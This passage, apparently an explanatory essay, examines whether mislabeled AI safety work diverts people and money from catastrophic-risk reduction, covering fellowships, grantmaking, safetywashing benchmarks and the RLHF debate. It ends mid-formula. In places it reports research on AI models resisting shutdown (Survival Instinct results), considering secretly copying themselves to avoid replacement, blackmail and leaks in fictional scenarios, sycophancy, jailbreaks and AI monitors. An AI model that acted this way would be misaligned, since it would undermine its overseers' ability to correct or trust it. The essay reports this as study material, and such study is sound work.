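# How mislabeled AI safety work diverts people and money from reducing catastrophic risk

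## Safety-motivated people and money, and why labels matter to them

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. The harms range from chatbots giving bad medical advice to future systems that people might be unable to switch off. Part of the field focuses mainly on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Safety-motivated people and donors choose jobs or grants mainly to reduce that risk.

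Some of these people worry that the "safety" label draws some of their work and money away from reducing catastrophic risk. For example, an engineer who wants to prevent a catastrophe might take a job with "safety" in the title and spend two years making a product follow instructions better. A donor might pay for a "safety" project whose main result is a more capable model. If this happens often, fewer people and less money are going toward preventing catastrophe than people in the field believe. It is hard to establish how often this happens or how much is lost when it does.

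### Who employs and funds them

Most newcomers to technical AI safety enter through a fellowship, which is a few months of paid research under an experienced mentor. MATS, one of the best known, runs for ten weeks in Berkeley and London and pays $5,000 a month. Its mentors come from nonprofits and from frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models. Anthropic also runs its own four-month fellowship. More than 200 people have taken part in it since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to full-time safety work at the company.

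Alumni of Pivotal, a smaller fellowship, have gone to the UK government's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, PhD programs, and nonprofits such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. A handful have founded organizations.

Companies pay their own safety staff, but nonprofits and many fellowships depend on grants. The largest grantmaker by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* says it changed its name because it increasingly directs money from many donors, not only from its main funder, Good Ventures. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.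 Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

In 2017, by contrast, donors gave about $9 million to AI safety, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety* by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours expects funding to keep growing because Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation may have tens of billions of dollars a year to give away once the two companies go public. Most of that could go to other causes, but even a small fraction would be several times what the field now spends.

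Governments and AI companies sometimes fund the same safety research. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has announced its first 60 grants and £27 million in total support for alignment research. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the project's backers. A university researcher can therefore work on a government grant from a program that a frontier AI company helps support.

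### Many applicants, few senior people

Roughly 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, based on an estimate from April of that year. One of these fellowships, MATS, received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made 126 offers (5.7%), according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Four years earlier, it accepted a third of its applicants. Pivotal accepts about 3% and says similar programs accept 1 to 5%.

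Those numbers are large for a small field. In May 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on a post about grantmaking, extrapolated from earlier counts to about 1,400 full-time workers in all of AI safety. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that this was probably too low because the earlier counts had missed company staff and university researchers. Even if the true number were 50% higher, there would be about as many fellows in a single year as people already working in the field.

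The field has much more trouble finding supervisors than finding junior researchers. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and heard repeatedly that organizations lack senior researchers who can mentor others. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality drops. Organizations therefore hire people who need almost no supervision, and they trust a recommendation from a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than credentials or even publications. MATS presents this as a synthesis of impressions, and it may be biased because it trains people itself, but the account fits the acceptance rates well.

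Funders also report being short of grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, where he works, would move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, he wrote, the money usually sits in an account for another year. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) also argued that good grants go unmade because nobody has time to make them.

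Muehlhauser was recruiting when he wrote this, and some of his readers were unconvinced. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for another fund, said he could immediately name five organizations that could absorb an extra $10 million. Muehlhauser answered that a good organization may still fall below Coefficient Giving's bar for the next dollar, or may be waiting in a queue that the staff cannot get through. Abramovitch divided his count of 1,400 workers by about 50 grantmakers, got 28 per grantmaker, and thought one person could handle more. He was told that grantmakers spend much of their time finding founders for organizations that do not exist yet, which a count of existing workers leaves out. That is a fair reply, but it makes the shortage nearly impossible to measure, because there is no limit to how many new organizations someone might want.

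Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done the same work if a person had not taken the job. It affects how much it matters when one person ends up in the wrong job. If a junior researcher turns down a fellowship place, dozens of others would gladly fill it, but a senior researcher who could have supervised four juniors may have no substitute.

### Capability work, reliability work and safetywashing

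Capability work is work that mainly makes AI systems able to do more. An example is training a model on a large new set of programming problems so that it can write longer programs.

Reliability work makes a product follow instructions and fail less often in ordinary use. If an engineer stops an airline's booking assistant from inventing refund rules, passengers benefit, but the chance of an AI catastrophe probably stays about the same. Some researchers, however, think the methods used for such repairs will also matter for much more powerful systems.

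Safetywashing is presenting work as safety work when it does little for safety. Adam Scholl proposed the word in *Safetywashing* (2022), by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies claim to be kinder to the environment than they are. A reader replied that people in AI ethics had been using it since 2018. Scholl's example was a young company that planned to train AI models to operate every API in the world (an API is an interface through which one program gives commands to another). The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence", apparently because the work would involve collecting feedback about what people want. Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, but admitted that he had spoken to nobody there and knew the company only from its website.

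People can safetywash without intending to deceive anyone. Scholl supposed that some of the hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels, a stock example of greenwashing, come from people who sincerely care. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use "safetywashing" in a narrower, statistical sense, applying it to safety benchmarks whose scores mostly track general capability.

As early as January 2023, Lizka Vaintrob warned in *Beware safety-washing* that if AI companies overstated their concern for safety, people would work for harmful projects, or give them money, without knowing about the harm. A company might pick whichever approach to safety suits it, say "safety" when it means that a model is unbiased and polite, or set up a safety team, show it off to journalists and give it little power. Vaintrob also expected that people would lose track of what "safety" means,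 the public would feel safer than it should, and companies would have less reason to do real safety work, which is expensive.

The claim about diverted people and money developed from that last item. Vaintrob gave no example of it from AI and did not count how many cases there were. She said she was not an expert and doubted that fighting safety-washing was the best use of most people's time.

One reader raised an objection that still applies. Anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so people may use accusations of mislabeling to attack those who favor a different approach. The same reader described a researcher who finds the arguments for human extinction flimsy and works on the harms of present systems. That researcher is making AI safer and can surely say so. Vaintrob granted much of this, and liked the more specific phrase "existential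 safety" for work aimed at the worst outcomes.

A label can be accurate for one reader and wrong for another. "Safety engineer" is a fair title for someone who stops a chatbot from insulting customers, but it misleads anyone who takes "safety" to mean reducing catastrophic risk, as a safety-motivated applicant well might. A job, grant or paper is therefore mislabeled if it is called safety work but mainly affects capability or reliability rather than catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been dishonest.

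### Why applicants and donors lean on the label

People choosing between two jobs often can't look at the work itself, though it would be a better guide than the job title. The people MATS interviewed described two kinds of safety role at frontier AI companies. Researchers test new ideas, and implementation staff build those ideas into products. Implementation staff must also make sure that a fix for harmful answers doesn't make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Outsiders cannot study the implementation work at all, so an applicant has only the job title, the advertisement and whatever the interviewers choose to explain.

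Fellowships disclose more, since they publish their mentors' names and their past papers, but applicants still sign up before knowing their project. Anthropic advertised its May and July 2026 cohorts to people "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" and left matching fellows to mentors and projects for later. By June, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) was describing a program with projects in AI safety, security and machine learning. Fellows can choose among the ideas that mentors pitch to them, but only after joining the program.

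Low acceptance rates probably make this worse. Someone who was accepted against odds of twenty or thirty to one is likely to have only one offer and little desire to question its label.

Donors are in a similar position, though they have better tools. According to 80,000 Hours, professional grantmakers get much of their information from applicants, who may slant it to improve their chances, so they also ask former colleagues and neutral experts. In AI safety, grantmakers rely less on calculation than on rules of thumb, gut feeling and talks with peers. They also work quickly. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. These grants may still be good, and a grantmaker who already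 knows the people may need no more than 12 days. A private donor who gives $5,000 after reading a website doesn't know the people, so the label may be most of the evidence that donor has.

Safety-motivated people want to lower the chance of catastrophe, but even with full access, nobody can see whether a piece of work has done so, including the people doing it. Ren and colleagues also describe the field as "poorly defined and inconsistently measured".

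### The claim in four premises

Suppose a company that sells a chatbot to banks offers an engineer, Dana, a job mislabeled as "AI safety engineer". The job is to make the chatbot follow each bank's instructions.

A mislabeled job diverts Dana if she would have gone elsewhere had the label been accurate. For example, she might have believed the title and turned down a job at a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, which she would otherwise have taken. But if she read the description closely, understood the job, and took it because the office is near her parents, she was not diverted, because she would have taken it under any title.

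If the nonprofit's second choice was as good as Dana and would otherwise have worked in advertising, the nonprofit got its tests done and the work on catastrophic risk lost nothing. If the second choice was much weaker, or the nonprofit left the post empty for a year, then Dana, though only one engineer, was misallocated, meaning that diverting her caused a net loss in risk reduction after counting who would otherwise have filled each place.

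The claim that mislabeled safety work diverts people and money from reducing catastrophic risk therefore needs four things to be true.

1. The label is wrong. Some of what goes by the name of safety work mainly advances capability or reliability.
2. The label changes choices. Safety-motivated people and donors pick this work because of its name, and would have picked something else under an accurate one.
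3. The changed choices cost risk reduction, even after allowing for replacements.
4. The total is large compared with all the people and money that go into catastrophic-risk reduction.

Most public argument is about the first premise, because anyone can read a paper or a job advertisement and dispute what to call it. Evidence for the second would have to come from the people who made the choice, since only they know what they believed when they signed. Assessing the third requires guessing what would have happened otherwise, and the answer may differ between a first-year fellow and a research manager. A critic who is right about every label in the field could still be wrong about the damage if most people in Dana's position knew what they were getting.

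## When is a safety label wrong?

Whether Dana's job title is wrong depends on what counts as safety work. People usually judge this by what the work aims at, whether it does more than improve general capability, or whether a company would do it anyway to sell its product, and these criteria often give conflicting answers.

### What the work aims at

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) say in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition includes work on both biased algorithms and AI-enabled terrorism. It excludes research with some other purpose, such as finding new forms of political representation that AI could make possible.

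Most research doesn't work out, but under this test a failed attempt to make models honest is still safety research, just as a failed cancer trial is still cancer research. A project can also have two aims and belong to two fields.

But anyone can state an aim. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that two papers could report similar experiments while only one frames them as a contribution to the safety of future systems. Ren and colleagues write in *Safetywashing* that some safety papers would look like ordinary capability papers if they were reframed and given a new author list. They blame readers who assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety work, companies that want to look responsible, and researchers who describe their projects in terms that a safety funder will like.

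### Comparing safety scores with capability scores

Ren and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on intentions, so in 2024 they compared scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If a company trains a larger model, changes nothing else, and gets a higher score on a "safety" benchmark, it can present an improvement that came only from size as progress on safety.

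They began with 26 openly available chat models, ranging from half a billion to 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They ran each model on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical exams and common sense, and put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They then rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others.

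They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. If B is the rescaled table and w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of benchmark j, then

capability score of model i = B<sub>i1</sub>w<sub>1</sub> + B<sub>i2</sub>w<sub>2</sub> + … + B<sub>i12</sub>w<sub>12</sub>

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table, because models that did well on one benchmark mostly did well on the rest. The scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

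Finally, they ran the models on each safety benchmark, reversed the scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated each benchmark's Spearman correlation with the capability score. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, 11 of the 12 capability benchmarks had correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 with the capability score, which is partly based on them.

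| Research area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising models that know more than people | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 0.81 |
| Matching human preferences ("alignment") | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| | BBQ (ambiguous questions) | −0.37 |
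| Resisting jailbreaks | Three sets of attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding harmful choices in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The figures for "alignment" were high because voters in Chatbot Arena choose between two anonymous answers and tend to prefer the one from the smarter model. Bias scores had little to do with capability. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, worked somewhat better on the more capable models.

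A strongly negative figure means safety got worse as capability grew. More capable models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them, and they knew more about biological, chemical and computer weapons. WMDP, which tests this weapons knowledge, is a knowledge test with the score inverted, so it is as closely tied to capability as any benchmark in the table. Ren and colleagues still think it is hard to misuse, because a company can't improve its score just by training a larger model.

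These figures describe open models from mid-2024, which newer models far surpass. Half of the 26 models came from two families, Llama and Qwen.

### Why TruthfulQA fails

TruthfulQA has 817 questions written to draw out popular misconceptions. For example, a question might ask whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Researchers have often used the benchmark in experiments on truthfulness and deception, and a model that avoids falsehoods sounds safer.

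A model can pick the right answer on TruthfulQA simply because it knows more. Scores correlated at 0.81 with capability and at 0.83 with the amount of computing used in training. The correlation with capability was 0.70 even for models without chat training, which might be expected to repeat the misconceptions in their data whatever their size. TruthfulQA checks answers only against the facts, so it doesn't test whether a model is honest, in the sense of saying what it believes to be true. A model that kept quiet about a flaw it had found in its user's plan could still get every question right.

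The correlation also depends on how the answers are scored. It was 0.33 when the chat models answered in their own words and another model judged only whether the answers were true. It rose to 0.73 when the answers also had to be informative, so that replies such as "I have no comment" no longer counted.

With calibration, one can see in the algebra how capability gets into a safety score. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, for which lower is better. If c is the model's stated confidence and p the share of answers given at that confidence that are correct, the Brier score is the average of

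(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Only the left-hand part of the Brier score formula concerns calibration. The right-hand part shrinks as a model that is usually right becomes more accurate. A model that is right 95% of the time, with a stated confidence that is always 85%, scores 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06. A weaker model that is right 60% of the time, with a stated confidence that is always 60%, is perfectly calibrated but has a much worse score of 0.24. Across the chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score, but only 0.20 with a measure built from the calibration part alone.

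Still, these correlations describe benchmarks, and a research project may use a benchmark for something other than ranking models. For example, researchers use GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, to study how people could supervise a model that knows more than they do. In one technique, two copies of a model debate the answer in front of a non-expert, who then picks a side. The relevant result is how much the debate helps the non-expert while the model stays the same, and the 0.78 correlation in the table doesn't measure that.

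Ren and colleagues reply that such good habits don't last. Early work on image recognition measured robustness in ways that controlled for capability, but later papers moved away from this. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions with clear answers only for comparison, yet Google DeepMind has reported scores on those questions as a safety result.

### What later studies found

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader version of this comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models similarly.

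Safety benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other, although the correlation with capability benchmarks was negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024, so the problem that Ren and colleagues described wasn't limited to the models they tested.

Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, tracked reasoning more closely than other measures of bias. Many companies report no other bias benchmark when they release a model. One BBQ question says that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The passage doesn't say. A prejudiced model answers "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Ren and colleagues had found a low correlation for BBQ's ambiguous questions, so the verdict on a benchmark can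 depend on the questions and score used.

Benchmark format is a more awkward problem for the method. In one analysis of how similarly pairs of benchmarks ranked models, a shared format, such as multiple choice, was about twice as strong a predictor as a shared concept. Ren and colleagues' main version of TruthfulQA is multiple choice, as are most of the capability benchmarks they used, so some of the 0.81 correlation may come from the format.

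Small samples can also make these correlations unreliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In their first nine models, one safety measure had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but with 20 models the correlation was 0.16. Two safety benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other in seven models (−0.64), but not in 18 (+0.02). The figures near 0.8 or 0.9 in the 2024 table are probably reliable, but I would not rely on the difference between 0.3 and 0.5.

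### Two hard cases

If a company uses one AI model to watch another and raise an alarm when it does something dangerous, a better watcher improves safety. Wang and colleagues tested this skill with R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 records of agents at work, which the model must sort into safe and unsafe. Accuracy, averaged over the two groups, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU scores. Under the capability test, a benchmark like this is suspect, even though it measures a skill that people worried about catastrophe very much want models to have.

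Ren and colleagues answer that if watchers improve whenever models improve, safety researchers should leave them alone and work on problems that will persist. That may be good advice about where to spend the next year, but it doesn't make "safety" the wrong word for the watcher. As watchers improve, models also need more watching. In the same study, the more capable models did *worse* at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44).

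Conversely, a benchmark can be uncorrelated with capability and measure nothing that matters. Randomly generated scores, for example, would pass a test for low correlation. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

R-Judge is a more realistic example. One of its measures, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe, had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. That makes it look separate from capability, but a model that always answered "safe" would get a perfect score while missing every danger. The official score instead rewards always answering "unsafe". It combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of dangers the model catches). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives a score of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69.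 Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than that.

MACHIAVELLI also passes the capability test, but it may not reveal much about how agents behave. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) object in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that it gives a model a short story and a few options to choose from. They imagine asking a model whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced. A real agent would have to piece the situation together from emails, files and irrelevant chatter, without a list of options. They say the evidence that models' answers differ from agents' behavior is still preliminary.

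*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms. On most of the others, a rude joke and instructions for a weapon can presumably each count as one failure. Such a benchmark could measure something quite separate from capability and still be nearly useless to someone worried about mass death.

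The capability test is therefore better at exposing bad safety claims than at confirming good ones. A company that cites TruthfulQA as proof of safety needs to justify that claim, but a low correlation with capability removes only one reason for doubt. Studies that change a single model can provide further evidence. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of failures in AI agents, reports that training aimed specifically at safety made agents much less vulnerable than general gains in capability would predict.

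### What a company would do anyway

On one view, work that a company needs in order to sell its product shouldn't count as safety work, because the company will pay for it anyway. For example, a bank won't buy a chatbot that invents interest rates, so the developer will pay somebody to fix the problem, whether or not that person has thought about catastrophic risk.

Ren and colleagues describe an argument of this type, which they call "business alignment". According to this argument, aligning a model with human values has in practice come to mean satisfying customers' preferences about code, summaries and copy editing. They list it under "dubious intuitive arguments" because they think such questions need measurement. The long dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that made chatbots far more useful, is partly about whether alignment has come to mean this.

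The business test does catch a problem that the other two miss. A project can have a sincere aim and a result clearly separate from capability and still add nothing, because the company would soon have done the work anyway.

Work that makes a company money often improves safety too. If strangers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email, customers will stay away, and a criminal could use the same weakness to do something much worse. Outsiders also can't see when or how well the company would have fixed the weakness otherwise. It might have done so two years later, or only well enough to get through a sales demonstration. A lack of profit doesn't show that research improves safety either, since plenty of unprofitable research is useless.

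The business test, whether a company would pay for a project itself, helps a donor judge whether their funding is replaceable. If the company would pay, the donor should not fund it, but the project may still be correctly labeled as safety work. Airlines would employ safety inspectors even if no law required it, because crashes are bad for business, and the inspectors' job title is still accurate.

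### The case for a broad definition

If Dana's work clearly prevents harm to the bank's customers, calling her title wrong assumes that "safety" means preventing catastrophes. Many researchers reject that assumption.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. They see this work as continuing what engineers have long done for aircraft and medicines. Other writers define the field similarly. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), for instance, includes whether a system reliably operates as it should.

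Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think the narrow definition shuts out people who work on safety for other reasons, gives the public the idea that safety is only about extinction, and turns anyone who doubts the extinction story against safety measures in general. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh added that what sounds like science fiction may put off practical lawmakers.

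Lazar and Nelson's *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) joined an effort to widen the field of AI safety, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the philosophical case for doing so. They argue, in part, that small and large harms often have the same cause. For example, a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data. Some catastrophes, such as the permanent loss of democracy, would be larger versions of harms that people already study.

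They also point out that researchers can experiment only on existing systems. Under the narrow definition, an experiment counts as safety work only if someone argues that its result will carry over to future systems, and most people who make that argument already accept the narrow view. Companies might even welcome a narrow definition, because it would let them talk about distant dangers while resisting rules that would affect them now.

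They respond to the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophes by arguing that funders should judge every project by how much harm it prevents. Work on catastrophic risk would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it doesn't.

This case is serious but has some weak points. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", so they were bound to find a lot of work on robustness. As they acknowledge, they also left out online forums and most papers that had not been peer-reviewed, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. Their review does establish that the broad usage is common and respectable.

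Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare a community that ranks all projects on merit with one that considers only catastrophes, and the first naturally does better. But a specialized field can be part of a sensible division of labor. A cancer institute can decline to fund flu research without misjudging the importance of flu.

Defenders of the narrow meaning have a long tradition behind them, which Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote about the dangers of machines in 1960. They also worry that the term could lose its meaning and its force if it covers everything, as Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* reported in 2024. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, suggested being more precise, so that people worried about deepfakes would talk about deepfakes.

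*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had already used "existential safety" for the narrow meaning. It also allows for overlap, since a fix for today's systems may help with much more powerful ones. But the fix may also stop working on those systems and leave people with a false sense of security.

If the broad definition is right, Dana's title is accurate, even if it misled her, and critics who call all reliability work mislabeled are wrong. But when a company trains a larger model and reports the higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, that label is doubtful under either definition, so critics of mislabeling have their strongest case there.

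The disagreement also affects how much harm a wrong choice does. If Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right that preventing catastrophes deserves no special priority, the world may lose little when an engineer moves from that work to fixing chatbots. Settling whether they are right would require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, which a definition of "safety" can't provide.

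## Research that improves products and may also reduce risk

Dual-purpose research improves products or capabilities and may also reduce catastrophic risk. It is hard to label because two people can agree on all of a paper's findings and still disagree about whether it was safety research. The best-known such disagreement is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT.

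### How RLHF works

Before RLHF, a language model has mostly learned to continue text. If someone types a question about baking, the model may answer it or add more baking questions, because web pages contain both. RLHF trains the model in three steps to behave like an assistant.

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Many people do this thousands of times.
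2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score. If answer A scores d points more than answer B, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−d</sup>). A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points means 95%.
3. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

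Because the reward model scores the answers, developers can train on far more of them than people could read. But the model being trained learns to write answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of a wrong answer that looks right.

### Why safety researchers developed it

RLHF began partly as alignment research. Nobody knows how to write down everything people want from an AI system. Paul Christiano explained in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that the simplest plausible plan is for people to judge what the system does and for developers to train it toward the behavior those people prefer. He first wrote about this plan in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020.

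Christiano didn't expect the simple version of training on human judgments to be enough. People may be unable to tell whether an action will turn out well, and a system might behave well during training and then cause trouble too quickly for anyone to correct it. He wanted researchers to work on those problems, but most of the ones he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail. He hoped a working version would change their minds. Some proposals for supervising very capable models, such as having two models debate in front of a person, need the same components.

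His colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018 to apply RLHF to language models. By the time Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, some of the team had begun putting the method into products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer app in history. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers with offensive remarks. RLHF let developers train a model to avoid such remarks, which made the model much easier to sell.

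### Whether RLHF did more harm than good

Some people in the field thought RLHF had made AI profitable and so hastened the dangerous systems it was supposed to help with. Christiano replied in January 2023 that its commercial effect was small. He argued that developers could get nearly the same result by training a model to copy good example conversations, and that companies would have started using RLHF eventually. His "wild guess" was that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

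He also doubted that keeping AI awkward to use was a good way to slow its development. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that painful taxes would turn the public against new ones. If models stayed awkward to use, people would underestimate them for longer and then invest more suddenly.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier to much less excitement. He also thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have. Christiano attributed the excitement more to the free and convenient chat window, and to a gap between what models could do and what the public knew, which he thought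 would have closed soon anyway.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka was counting all AI investment in 2023, which he estimated at $200–500 billion, so his $10 billion increase was 2–5% of the total. Christiano could accept an increase of that size. He guessed that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka still thought the $10 billion did three to five times more harm than average AI investment, because more of it went directly toward human-level AI.

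The evidence about RLHF itself was messy. OpenAI had two similar models, one trained by copying highly rated answers and the other by RLHF, but nobody outside the company knew whether they differed in other ways. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for being hostile to users. Habryka took this as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF couldn't be sold, but he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained Bing. As evidence against his view, people seemed to like Character.AI's chatbots, which apparently got most of their personality from prompts and example dialogs.

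Another commenter objected that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers can't take much credit for its benefits either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters a lot. That is true, but it applies to the harm too. If safety researchers got to study RLHF a year early, companies may also have got to sell it a year early, and neither side could measure which mattered more.

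By 2025 RLHF was standard practice, and whether anyone should have developed it was mostly a historical question. Safety researchers now write more about its limits. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) treat human feedback as the ordinary way to train an assistant, but conclude that models doing work people can't check will need something else. In a LessWrong post on the paper, they warn that RLHF might train models to tell people what they want to hear.

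Christiano had written that research on RLHF isn't automatically alignment research, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. He also predicted that better forms of feedback would keep making products more useful, so people would keep raising the same objection. Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, coauthored Wen's paper, which drew this objection within two months.

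### The complaint about the Anthropic Fellows Program

In August 2025, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic urged LessWrong readers to apply to the company's fellowship, which he called safety-focused. A reader named Joseph replied that two papers from the previous round were clearly not mainly about safety. He advised applicants to make sure they wouldn't end up on a project like that.

*Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program*, the company's launch announcement, offered 10 to 15 people six months of full-time "AI safety research" with a matched mentor. Its examples included scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard to check unaided.

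One of Joseph's two papers was about reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering and usually do better when they write more. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) looked for tasks on which these models do worse when they reason more.

Some of the tasks are trivial. The model might have to count an apple and an orange in a question that also includes irrelevant probabilities, and the answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it didn't reason, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. With five distractions in the question, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest.

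Gema and colleagues also had models predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, but several models gave more weight to sleep and stress as they reasoned longer. Showing the models a few examples of students with their real grades largely fixed this. On logic puzzles, the longest answers had more second-guessing and more mistakes.

The section on alignment uses 15 older tests of attitudes that might matter in advanced AI. In one, Survival Instinct, the model might read that its developers have built a better assistant and will unplug it, and be asked whether that is okay. With more reasoning, the share of answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose slightly from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3, and barely changed for R1. Results on the other tests were mostly flat or noisy. Gema and colleagues say they focused on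 Survival Instinct because its trends were clear, so it isn't typical of the 15.

Joseph was right that most of the paper is not about AI safety. Most of it is closer to reliability work, since three of its four groups of tasks test counting, prediction and logic, and any company that sells a reasoning model would want to fix mistakes in those areas.

Still, safety researchers have a reason to look for such tasks. Ren and colleagues want them to work on lasting problems, and looking for things that get worse with more computing is one way to find them. The paper also recommends testing a model's safety at many reasoning lengths, because a model may seem safe in short answers but not in long ones. The advice is useful, though the evidence for it is mainly one model's answers to a multiple-choice questionnaire.

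### Training a model on its own labels

The other paper Joseph objected to was the one by Wen and colleagues. They wanted to train a model without human judgments, and their method has the model label its own training examples. In a math task, for instance, each example is a proposed solution and the label is "true" or "false". The method searches for a set of labels D with a high score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

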